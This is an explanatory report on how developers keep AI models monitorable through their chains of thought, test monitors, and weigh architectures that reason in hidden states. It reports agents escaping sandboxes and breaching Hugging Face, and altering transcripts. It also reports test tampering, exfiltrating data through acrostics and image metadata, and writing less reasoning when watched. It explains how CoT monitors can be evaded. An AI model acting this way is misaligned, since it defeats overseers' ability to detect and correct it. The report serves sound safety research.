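# Designing AI models to stay monitorable, and what it costs

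## What makes an AI model monitorable

Monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as they intended. This definition comes from the *Technical primer* (December 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government. The definition covers a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

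Monitorability has become pressing because companies now deploy AI models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to work through long tasks with little human supervision. A monitor is a person or program that checks an agent's behaviour for errors or unauthorised conduct. How well a monitor can do this depends partly on the developer's earlier choices about how to build the network, how to train it, and how much it writes down as it works. Those choices can raise costs or reduce performance.

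### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes on the output of the layer before it. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. The calculation then runs again with that token added to the text.

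Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought (CoT), a text for its own use in which it tries out steps, checks them and changes course. Earlier chat models usually began their answer at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as using more computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer, and reports especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The extra computation happens during inference, which means running a trained model.

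Writing helps because of the direction in which information moves. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain the point for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, but inside the network information only travels upward through the layers. A result that appears in layer 50 cannot return to layer 10 for more work unless the model writes it out as a token, which then enters again at the bottom. The CoT therefore serves as working memory. As a rough calculation, a network with L layers can perform at most L steps in a row on the way to a single token. If it writes T tokens first, the longest possible chain grows to about L × (T + 1). For 60 layers and a CoT of 1,000 tokens, that is 60 steps without the text and about 60,000 with it. (Recurrent depth, a design that passes data through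 the same layers several times before producing a token, loosens this limit.)

Training also affects monitorability. Developers make reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model's attempts are scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the simplest form, only the final answer is scored, so training changes the CoT only to the extent that this improves the answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the CoT may therefore contain things that training penalises in the output, such as a plan to cheat. If developers start to reward the CoT for looking good, the model may learn to leave such things out.

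### A property and an activity

Monitoring is something people do. Monitorability belongs to the model, and a model can have plenty of it while nobody is looking.

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring was not running, but would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded set of monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and over 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions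 during training*. Both claims come from OpenAI, and a known incident is an easy test for monitors. Still, they suggest that nobody was reading evidence that could have revealed the attack before the breach.

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning is harder to fix than a missing monitor. A company can turn on a monitor after release, but it may have to retrain or replace the model before a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor can be useful.

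In practice, a model's monitorability cannot be fully separated from the monitor's ability, because measuring it requires a monitor. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses monitors' performance to find out what makes a system easier or harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when it had more computing time. A monitorability score therefore applies to a model paired with a particular monitor, and two models' scores are comparable only if the same monitor was used for both.

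### What a monitor can read

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing program. One test fails because the program returns an invoice total of 12.05 instead of 12.50. The agent changes the expected total in the test file to 12.05, reruns the tests and reports that they all pass, even though the program still undercharges customers.

The agent's output, its closing message, is accurate but unhelpful to a monitor. Its actions are more useful. The log of its tool calls, which are commands to edit a file or run a program, contains an edit to the test but none to the program. This is suspicious but not proof, because tests can contain mistakes and a good engineer sometimes corrects them. A monitor that flags every edited test will soon exhaust the people who review its alerts.

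The CoT can show why the agent changed the expected figure. If the agent wrote that the rounding code was hard to follow and that changing the figure would be quicker, the monitor has evidence that it was taking a shortcut. If the agent worked out the invoice by hand and got 12.05, the same edit looks like a legitimate correction. Passages that reveal misbehavior are often blunt. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

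Reading activations requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights or activations as well as its inputs and outputs. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular pattern in activations. Here, engineers might train it on runs with and without test tampering. A probe can raise a flag even when the CoT contains nothing suspicious. But it returns only a score, with no details about invoices or rounding, and it may miss tampering that differs from its training examples.

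These sources also differ in how easily an agent can falsify them. Henry notes that after the Hugging Face breach, METR's investigators found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The alterations were small, though METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. An agent has no similarly simple way to edit its own activations. But methods for fully interpreting activations are immature, and Korbak and colleagues think that making them reliable enough for overseeing agents will take further breakthroughs.

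Developers can combine all the sources. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which probes screen activity using little compute and are set to allow false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the monitored agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious cases. The system also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag to review, to check what they miss. For the billing program, a probe might flag the run, the log would show where the edit was made, and the CoT would help explain it.

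### Counting a monitor's errors

Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. The true positive rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags.

If the coding agent improperly alters a test in 20 of 10,000 runs, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 18 of the 20. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,980 harmless runs, so only about 15% of its alerts would be real. When misconduct is rare, a small change in the false positive rate can double or halve the reviewers' work. The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to alerts. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a high false positive rate may be acceptable if the agent simply tries again after an alert and doing so takes little time or compute.

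Access to the CoT generally improves these figures. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with the CoT outperformed monitors that saw only actions in practical settings. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports one large exception, from a British security simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the runs that contained violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full CoT.

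OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of runs nor a cause, so this result is weak evidence by itself. A plausible excuse in the CoT may have led the monitor to pass an action it would otherwise have flagged. The institute also warns that models of one family may share blind spots, but that alone does not explain the drop, because the same monitor read both versions. A CoT is evidence about a model's actions, but a monitor that relies on it instead of checking the actions can do worse than one without access to the CoT.

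### Why a model reasons in text at all

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write its reasoning down. The first is necessity, where the task is too hard for the model to complete without a chain of thought. The second is propensity, where the model could complete the task without one but tends to write its reasoning out anyway, a habit it acquired in training.

Changing one number in a test file takes so little reasoning that a capable model could do it with no CoT. A monitor reading the CoT would see evidence of the change beforehand only if the agent writes about such changes out of habit. Planting a flaw across a dozen files so that human reviewers miss it takes more reasoning. The agent has to work out what the reviewers will check, divide the flaw into harmless-looking pieces and keep the pieces consistent. If that takes more successive steps than the model's layers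 can perform in one pass, the agent has to write some of the plan in its CoT.

If a model cannot carry out sabotage without writing about it, and its CoT is readable and contains no trace of sabotage, the monitor has some reason to believe that no sabotage is under way. The monitor cannot draw that conclusion if the model writes out its reasoning only from habit. Such habits help a monitor catch misconduct but do little to help it rule misconduct out. In the billing case, a blank CoT could mean that the agent did nothing wrong, or that it did the small amount of reasoning required in its activations, without writing it down. Habits can also fade under further training, or give way when a model has information that someone is reading its CoT.

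Even if a model has to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks, monitoring that text gives assurance only under three conditions. First, the text has to be in language people understand. It usually is, because models learn from human writing, but nothing in the architecture requires it. Second, the model has to write down the incriminating part of its reasoning, and it might write out only the innocent steps and keep the rest in its activations. Third, the dangerous act has to be hard enough to require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is true of many of the gravest risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, but they leave open whether it is true in general. An agent with access to a power grid, for example, might be able to do damage without an elaborate plan.

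The set of tasks that require a CoT also shrinks as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two indicators that roughly match the two reasons. The first, no-CoT capability, is how well a model solves problems without writing a CoT. As it rises, fewer tasks require one. The second, CoT controllability, is how reliably a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own CoT. A model with higher controllability is better able to depart from its usual habits. The researchers found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a CoT, and that RL and training on model-written data can raise controllability. They call both indicators imperfect, and expect CoT monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,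 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view from the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. They report that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

The CoT also leaves things out. Exame describes an April 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, another AI developer, added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava weakens the finding somewhat, because a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them.

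However, a monitor can catch misbehavior without a full record of the model's computation. In the billing case, one sentence about changing the expected figure is enough, whatever else the model left out. The omissions matter mainly when a CoT shows no sign of misbehavior, because the model may have left that out too.

### How monitorability became a design question

Developers adopted chain-of-thought reasoning because it improved answers, and being able to read it was a by-product. In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to treat the ability to read it as something they could lose. The paper's roughly forty authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, who wrote in a personal capacity.

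They argued that readable reasoning depends on how companies currently build and train models, and that ordinary engineering could end it. More RL might make the text drift away from legible English, because rewarding correct answers does not reward legibility. Rewarding a short or inoffensive CoT might make it reflect the reasoning behind the answer less accurately. Training only on the final output could have a milder effect of the same kind, since the same weights produce both the CoT and the output. Models with new architectures might reason without text. A company could take any of these steps to improve speed or accuracy, without intending to hide the model's reasoning.

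The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests), and use the scores when they decide what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The paper allows for exceptions. Process supervision, which rewards good steps of reasoning as well as good answers, might improve a model's behavior enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, leaves room for the same exception.

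This position paper has no experiments of its own, and its recommendations are not binding. Its contribution was to make monitorability one of the things developers consider while designing a model.

### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives an example. A company can deploy a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is equally capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

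This is the inference part of the tax, and the coding agent's maker would incur it on every repair. Training can add to the tax. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, for instance, discards the work done since. The tax also includes forgone capability, because the company may reject an architecture whose reasoning is hidden even though it writes better code. This loss is the hardest to estimate, since nobody sees how the rejected model would have performed.

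The rest of the spending goes to monitors and staff. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. According to Business Today, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Responding that fast requires a program that monitors the model continuously and a person on duty.

These costs affect each other. *Monitoring Monitorability* found in tests that extra computing time improved a weak monitor more steeply when the monitor could read the CoT. A company that spends less on keeping reasoning readable may therefore have to spend some of the savings on monitors, and get less improvement from each unit of computing.

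## How developers test whether a model is still monitorable

A developer that tries to keep a model monitorable needs to check whether it is succeeding, and to check again with every new version. Some tests grade the text of the chain of thought (CoT) itself. Others give the evidence to a monitor and count the monitor's mistakes. Developers also test whether a model could work without readable reasoning, or disguise its reasoning, even if it has never done so.

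### Grading the text

The cheapest test asks one language model to grade another's CoT. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The grader receives a question, the model's CoT and its answer, and gives two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility is how easily the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the CoT. A model that reasons in Chinese about an English question scores low on legibility but can still get full marks for coverage, because a translation would show every step.

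The researchers graded the CoT only on hard problems that the model had solved. On an easy problem, the CoT may justify an answer the model could have reached without it. On a failed problem, the CoT may be muddled because the problem was too hard, and a low score would then reflect the model's ability. When a model solves a hard problem, it must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere, and the test checks whether it did so in the CoT.

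To check the grader, the researchers took a good chain of thought (CoT) about balancing a chemical reaction and made it worse by hand. They replaced its explanations with increasingly flowery language and finally with random characters, or cut out more and more of the derivation. They adjusted the grading instructions until the scores matched their expectations, then used software to damage a larger set of CoTs. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced legibility scores to half the maximum or less. Deleting steps lowered coverage scores but often left legibility scores unchanged.

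Five models from 2025 scored close to the maximum on both legibility and coverage. Legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second run with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader gave similar results, but both graders are Gemini models, so this does not rule out a bias towards that family.

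Because scores are this close to the maximum, the test is better at detecting a drop in monitorability than at ranking models. It also has a large blind spot, because a model can reach its answer one way, write out a different, plausible derivation, and still get full marks on both scales. Emmons and colleagues say that their method measures how monitorable a model is by default, and that developers still need separate tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

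### Counting the monitor's mistakes

A clear and complete CoT can still fail to reveal misconduct, so OpenAI tests monitors directly. A model does a task, a second model acts as monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare its answer with the truth. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the suite contains three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
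- A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test concerns a feature of the result that researchers can check for themselves. In the billing example, they could inspect the files to see whether the agent had tampered with the test, then see whether a monitor could tell from the CoT.

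*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind the suite, uses g-mean², which multiplies the true positive rate (the share of bad runs the monitor catches) by the true negative rate (the share of harmless runs it doesn't flag). A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones scores 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89. One that decides by tossing a coin scores 0.25. One that never flags anything scores 0, even though it would be right 99.8% of the time if only 20 runs in 10,000 were bad.

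F1, a more common score, combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alerts that are real, but it also depends on how often the model misbehaves. With 20 bad runs in 10,000, the monitor that scored 0.89 above has an F1 of 0.26. With 200 bad runs, its F1 rises to 0.75, although it is no better at telling good runs from bad. A developer comparing two models by F1 could mistake worse behavior for better monitorability.

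The g-mean² score has a different drawback. It barely changes when false alarms add to the reviewers' workload. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the number of false alarms doubles, but the score falls only from 0.89 to 0.88.

Intervention tests also need many repetitions, because a model may give the hinted answer by chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the hint has no effect and the model gives the hinted answer half the time anyway, the difference in how often it gives that answer between the two sets of runs will still have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and it will be positive for nearly half of such problems. The team's earlier method kept every problem with a positive difference, so it penalised monitors for failing to detect influences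 that did not exist.

This caused a false alarm during one large reinforcement learning (RL) run. Monitors seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) because the hints had almost stopped affecting the model, and most of the remaining effect was noise.

The new method uses 18 runs from each condition to decide whether a hint had a real effect, and the other 12 to compute the score. The same lucky draw can no longer both qualify a problem for the test and inflate its result. After the correction, too few problems qualified late in the run for the team to report a score. The drawback is that the test now excludes weak influences. If the model gives the hinted answer about half the time overall, the hint has to shift its choices by roughly 30 percentage points to qualify.

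### Doing without the text

Testers measure a model's no-CoT capability by turning off its chain-of-thought reasoning and seeing which problems it can still solve. They also have to keep it from reasoning in a long answer or in tool calls, so some of OpenAI's tasks require an immediate numerical answer.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do far more without a chain of thought (CoT) than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that its no-CoT time horizon may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model could carry out any misconduct that fits within that horizon without written reasoning, leaving a monitor only its actions to examine.

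The score measures what a model can do without written reasoning, but not how often it will skip written reasoning in ordinary use. It may also understate the risk from agents, because a test that requires one immediate answer does not show whether an agent could spread a plan over hundreds of small actions, each simple enough to need no written reasoning.

### Controlling the text

CoT controllability is the other ability that could undermine monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the CoT, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a word central to the problem. The problems cover exam questions, tool use and software repair. The score is the share of CoTs that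 follow the instruction.

The researchers tested 13 models, which scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's 15.4% is the maximum for "current" frontier models, so that figure may exclude the older Claude model.

The Decoder reports that the same models complied in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases when the instruction applied to their final output, so the low scores did not come from misunderstanding the instructions. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, noted the mistake in its CoT, and then used it four more times.

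Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and longer reasoning reduced that control. When researchers trained one small open model on mathematics with RL, its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but warned that nobody understood why it was low or knew whether it would stay low.

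The tasks are only a proxy for whether a model can hide its reasoning from a monitor. Writing in lowercase doesn't hide anything, and a model that does it badly could still be good at leaving a plan out of its chain of thought. The models were also following a user's request. A better test would check whether a model with a harmful goal of its own could shape its chain of thought to avoid detection, but that is much harder to arrange.

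### What the tests found in GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring result held for about six months. OpenAI compared models on CoTs of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens, because long CoTs are harder to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The comparison covers only the question-answering benchmarks in CoT-Control, though OpenAI says these results closely track those on the full suite.

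In one example of such control, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote in its CoT about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. It could do this because it didn't need the CoT to find the name. Some of its controllability may therefore come from its no-CoT capability, and OpenAI reports that the increases in the two were correlated. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion is mostly a risk on tasks that take little written reasoning.

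Astra also did worse in the monitor tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor. When the monitor saw only the CoT, its scores were lower for Astra than for Sol at most CoT lengths. Much of the gap came from Astra writing less, sometimes nothing or almost nothing. Astra also tended to write less when told that a monitor was reading its CoT.

The difference shrank when Astra wrote more, but it remained in some tests. In one set of health questions, material the researchers added shifted Astra's answers, while its CoT gave reasons that looked independent of that material. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not treat this wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but the result for a monitor is similar whether or not the concealment is deliberate.

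Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions. On some tasks this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the added material. On another task, where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding the theft. It usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments on a web page, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. Monitors with both kinds of evidence still did worse on Astra overall.

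Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation from November 2026, quotes a passage that describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring in some tests.

### Tracing the causes

In a November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI examined four possible causes of a drop in monitorability: initial training on text, architecture, RL and model-written training data. It used no-CoT capability and controllability as proxies for monitorability.

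Better text prediction is linked to better no-CoT reasoning, which is awkward for developers because better prediction is one of their goals for initial training. The study measured prediction by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also improved no-CoT reasoning.

RL, like model-written data, can raise controllability. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose over the course of RL. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the CoT through grading, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain the rise. It was still investigating the cause when it released the model. In the March study, RL made a model's CoT harder to control, but that model was small and trained on mathematics, so the result was a poor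 guide to the much broader training of a leading commercial model.

The lifecycle study forecasts that models will become harder to monitor, based on two abilities that it calls imperfect proxies. A model could have both abilities and still write its reasoning openly, and one with neither could still become unreadable, for instance if its text drifts away from English. The forecast is best read as a warning that two of the obstacles to hidden reasoning are getting weaker, not a measurement of how much reasoning models hide.

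### Four indicators for each release

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose figures that developers should publish. In an earlier version, written for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, Davies and Oliver Guest asked developers to give outside researchers access to the CoT and to report four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Bearman's version, from November, counts access as a fifth indicator and expands it to include details of the model's architecture.

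| Indicator | What testers feed in | What they score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | CoTs from problems the model solved | Average legibility, from 0 to 4 | Whether the text reflects the model's computation |
| Faithfulness | Questions with added hints, and CoTs with altered or reworded steps | Whether the CoT mentions the hints, and whether the alterations hurt performance | Influences that nobody thought to test |
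| Detection | Runs that contain harmful behavior | Share of harmful behaviors that escape the monitoring system | False alarms on harmless runs |
| Uplift | The same runs shown as actions, as CoT and as both | How much the CoT improves the monitor's performance | Why the improvement grew or shrank |

Developers need several tests for faithfulness because a chain of thought can misrepresent a model's reasoning in different ways. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, which testers look for by planting hints. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Testers look for this by altering the chain of thought and seeing whether performance drops as expected. The model may also encode information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing the chain of thought would make it perform worse.

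Tests of faithfulness can disagree. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Guan and colleagues argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard. A model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

Detection is closer to what a developer wants to know, but a monitor that flagged every run would score perfectly on the proposed figure. A developer should therefore publish the false positive rate beside it. Davies and Bearman also ask developers to explain any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use.

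Developers use uplift to test whether the CoT is worth preserving at all. Uplift can shrink because the CoT has become less informative, which is bad, or because monitors have become better at reading actions, which is good. A developer therefore needs the monitor's scores with and without the CoT, as well as the difference between them. Uplift can also be negative, as in the British simulation in which a monitor missed more violations after it received the CoT, so Davies and Bearman want at least one test scenario with biased reasoning in the CoT.

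### Comparing scores from one version to the next

Controllability scores are hard to compare when they were measured at different CoT lengths, because longer CoTs are harder to control. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3% of its CoTs at a length of 10,000 characters. The score for GPT-5.5 Thinking is nearly six times as high, at 1.7%. But 10,000 characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, at least twice the length used for GPT-5.5 Thinking, so the difference might come entirely from length.

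Comparing companies is harder still. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how they define legibility and how they test faithfulness. The companies also use different monitors and tasks. Outside testers can also face restrictions. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process Astra's full CoT only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

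To compare two of its models fairly, a developer has to use the same tasks, monitor and scoring method for both. If any of these changes, it has to run the old models again, so it must keep them available and pay for the extra runs. Guan and colleagues did this after correcting their method, and added the new results to the documentation for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. An intervention test with 200 problems, five settings for reasoning effort and 60 runs per problem at each setting would take 60,000 runs for each model, not counting the computation needed for monitoring.

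The developer also has to decide whether to compare models at the same effort setting or at the same length of text. Astra writes much less than Sol at the medium setting, so the gap in monitorability between them looks larger when the setting is the same than when the length is the same. Matching by length shows whether the text has become less informative. But a monitor will receive whatever the deployed model writes at a given setting, so publishing only the length-matched comparison would hide much of Astra's decline.

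Good behavior can make monitorability harder to measure. OpenAI doesn't report an outcome-property score if there are fewer than three positive cases, because so few cases are weak evidence of how well a monitor works. A model that rarely misbehaves may therefore have no reliable score for when it does. Testers can instruct the model to misbehave, but they then measure how it acts under instruction.

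Davies and Bearman suggest publishing the indicators every quarter or with each new model, and testing faithfulness both before and after post-training, the stage that includes RL. They leave the choice of tests to developers, partly to make the indicators harder to game. But when a developer changes its test, its new results can't be compared directly with its old ones. Running both tests on at least one model would link the two sets of results, though it would require extra testing.

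Even an unchanged test can lose its value if models learn to recognise it. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. The models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a model writes differently when it suspects a test, a stable score may be weak evidence about the CoTs that monitors read in everyday use. Developers need some tests that closely resemble ordinary work, and must replace them as models learn to distinguish them from it.

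## Architecture: reasoning in text or in hidden states

OpenAI's lifecycle study lists architecture as one of four things that can make a model harder to monitor. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the later layers can return to the earlier layers only as written tokens. Some newer designs run the same layers several times before they produce a token, and others carry activations directly from one step to the next. A monitor then has less text to read for the same amount of reasoning.

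### Three designs, step by step

Suppose the coding agent has to trace a wrong invoice total through 250 function calls, each of which needs the result of the one before. Assume its network has 100 layers and each layer can resolve one call. Real layers don't divide work so neatly, but the simplification helps explain the role of text.

An ordinary transformer resolves the first 100 calls in one pass before it runs out of layers. It then has to write the intermediate result as tokens, which become input to the second pass. That pass reaches call 200, the model writes down another intermediate result, and the third pass produces the answer. A monitor can read both intermediate results before the answer.

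The model does keep some work that it doesn't write out, because it caches activations from earlier tokens and can use them when processing later ones. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the cache only carries information from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 61 of a new token can read only what layers 1 to 60 computed for earlier tokens. In a 100-layer model, a half-finished result from layer 90 can therefore go through only ten more layers, however many tokens follow.

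A looped transformer sends data through some or all of its layers more than once before it picks a token. If the agent's network runs its whole stack twice, it reaches call 200 before it has to write, and the monitor sees one intermediate result. With three loops, the monitor sees only the answer. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a language model with a block of layers that can repeat any number of times at inference. It has 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, two of Huginn's layers take in the token, four form the loop and two produce the output. Thirty loops would give 2 + 4 × 30 + 2 = 124 layer steps from eight stored layers.

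The third design passes hidden states from one step to the next. In COCONUT, a 2024 proposal from Meta, the model reasons without producing tokens, feeding its top-layer activations back in as the next input. The agent would get through all 250 calls in three passes, as the ordinary transformer did, but without writing any text between them.

Wang and colleagues kept the text and added a hidden route beside it. Their model picks a token as usual, then combines that token with the top-layer state from the same step to form the next input:

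next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the hidden state, e is the list of numbers that represents the token, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token only scales parts of it. Such a model can write an ordinary-looking chain of thought (CoT) while also carrying information in the hidden state that a monitor can't see.

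### What a token can carry

The argument for these designs starts from how little information a token holds. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 words and word pieces conveys at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. A hidden state of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, occupies 160,000 bits, about 9,000 times as much. After each step, an ordinary model discards the top-layer state and keeps the token. If the model needs anything else from that state, such as a runner-up answer, it has to write it out in more tokens or compute it again.

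The factor of 9,000 compares the most information a token can carry with the storage size of a hidden state, which can be much larger than the information the state usefully carries. A ten-megapixel photograph of a single word, for example, takes up megabytes but conveys only that word. Many of the 10,000 numbers in a hidden state move together, later layers respond to only some of their combinations, and changing the last few bits of each number usually makes no difference to the output. The model also has to learn to store something useful in the state and read it back. Tokens also fall short of their limit, adding only about 3.3 bits each on average at a perplexity of 10.

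There is therefore no reason to expect a 9,000-fold gain in reasoning from passing hidden states forward. But *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), a later design, still passes the final state along because it preserves information about possible alternatives, which is lost when the model chooses a token. This also gives shallower parts of the network direct access to what deeper parts computed at the previous token. The design leaves out the shallower results because ordinary attention, the mechanism that reads the cache, can already reach them.

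### Counting the steps nobody can read

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the difference between these designs in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. Only steps that depend on one another count, so a million multiplications done in parallel add one step.

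For a network with 100 layers that runs for 1,000 tokens or hidden steps, a rough count in layers gives:

| Design | What carries work forward | Longest chain without text, in layer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The written token | 100 |
| Looped transformer, whole stack run twice | Activations within a token, then the written token | 200 |
| Recurrent layers, which pass a state sideways along the text | The token and a state that stays at its own layer | About 1,100 |
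| Hidden states fed back to the bottom | The top-layer activations | 100,000 |

Recurrent layers lengthen the chain of hidden computation comparatively little. In a 100-layer model run for 1,000 steps, they carry information from one step to the next but never from a higher layer to a lower one, so the longest chain is about 1,100 operations. If the model feeds its top-layer state back into the bottom layer, the chain can pass through all 100 layers at every step, for a total of about 100,000 operations.

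The ordinary transformer also performs about 100,000 layer steps in a row over 1,000 tokens, but its opaque depth is only 100 because it produces text after every pass. Wang and colleagues correctly state that their design does not change how total serial depth grows during generation. The design still raises opaque depth about a thousandfold in this example, because the computation no longer has to pass through text. These two claims are easy to confuse, which matters when a company describes its own model.

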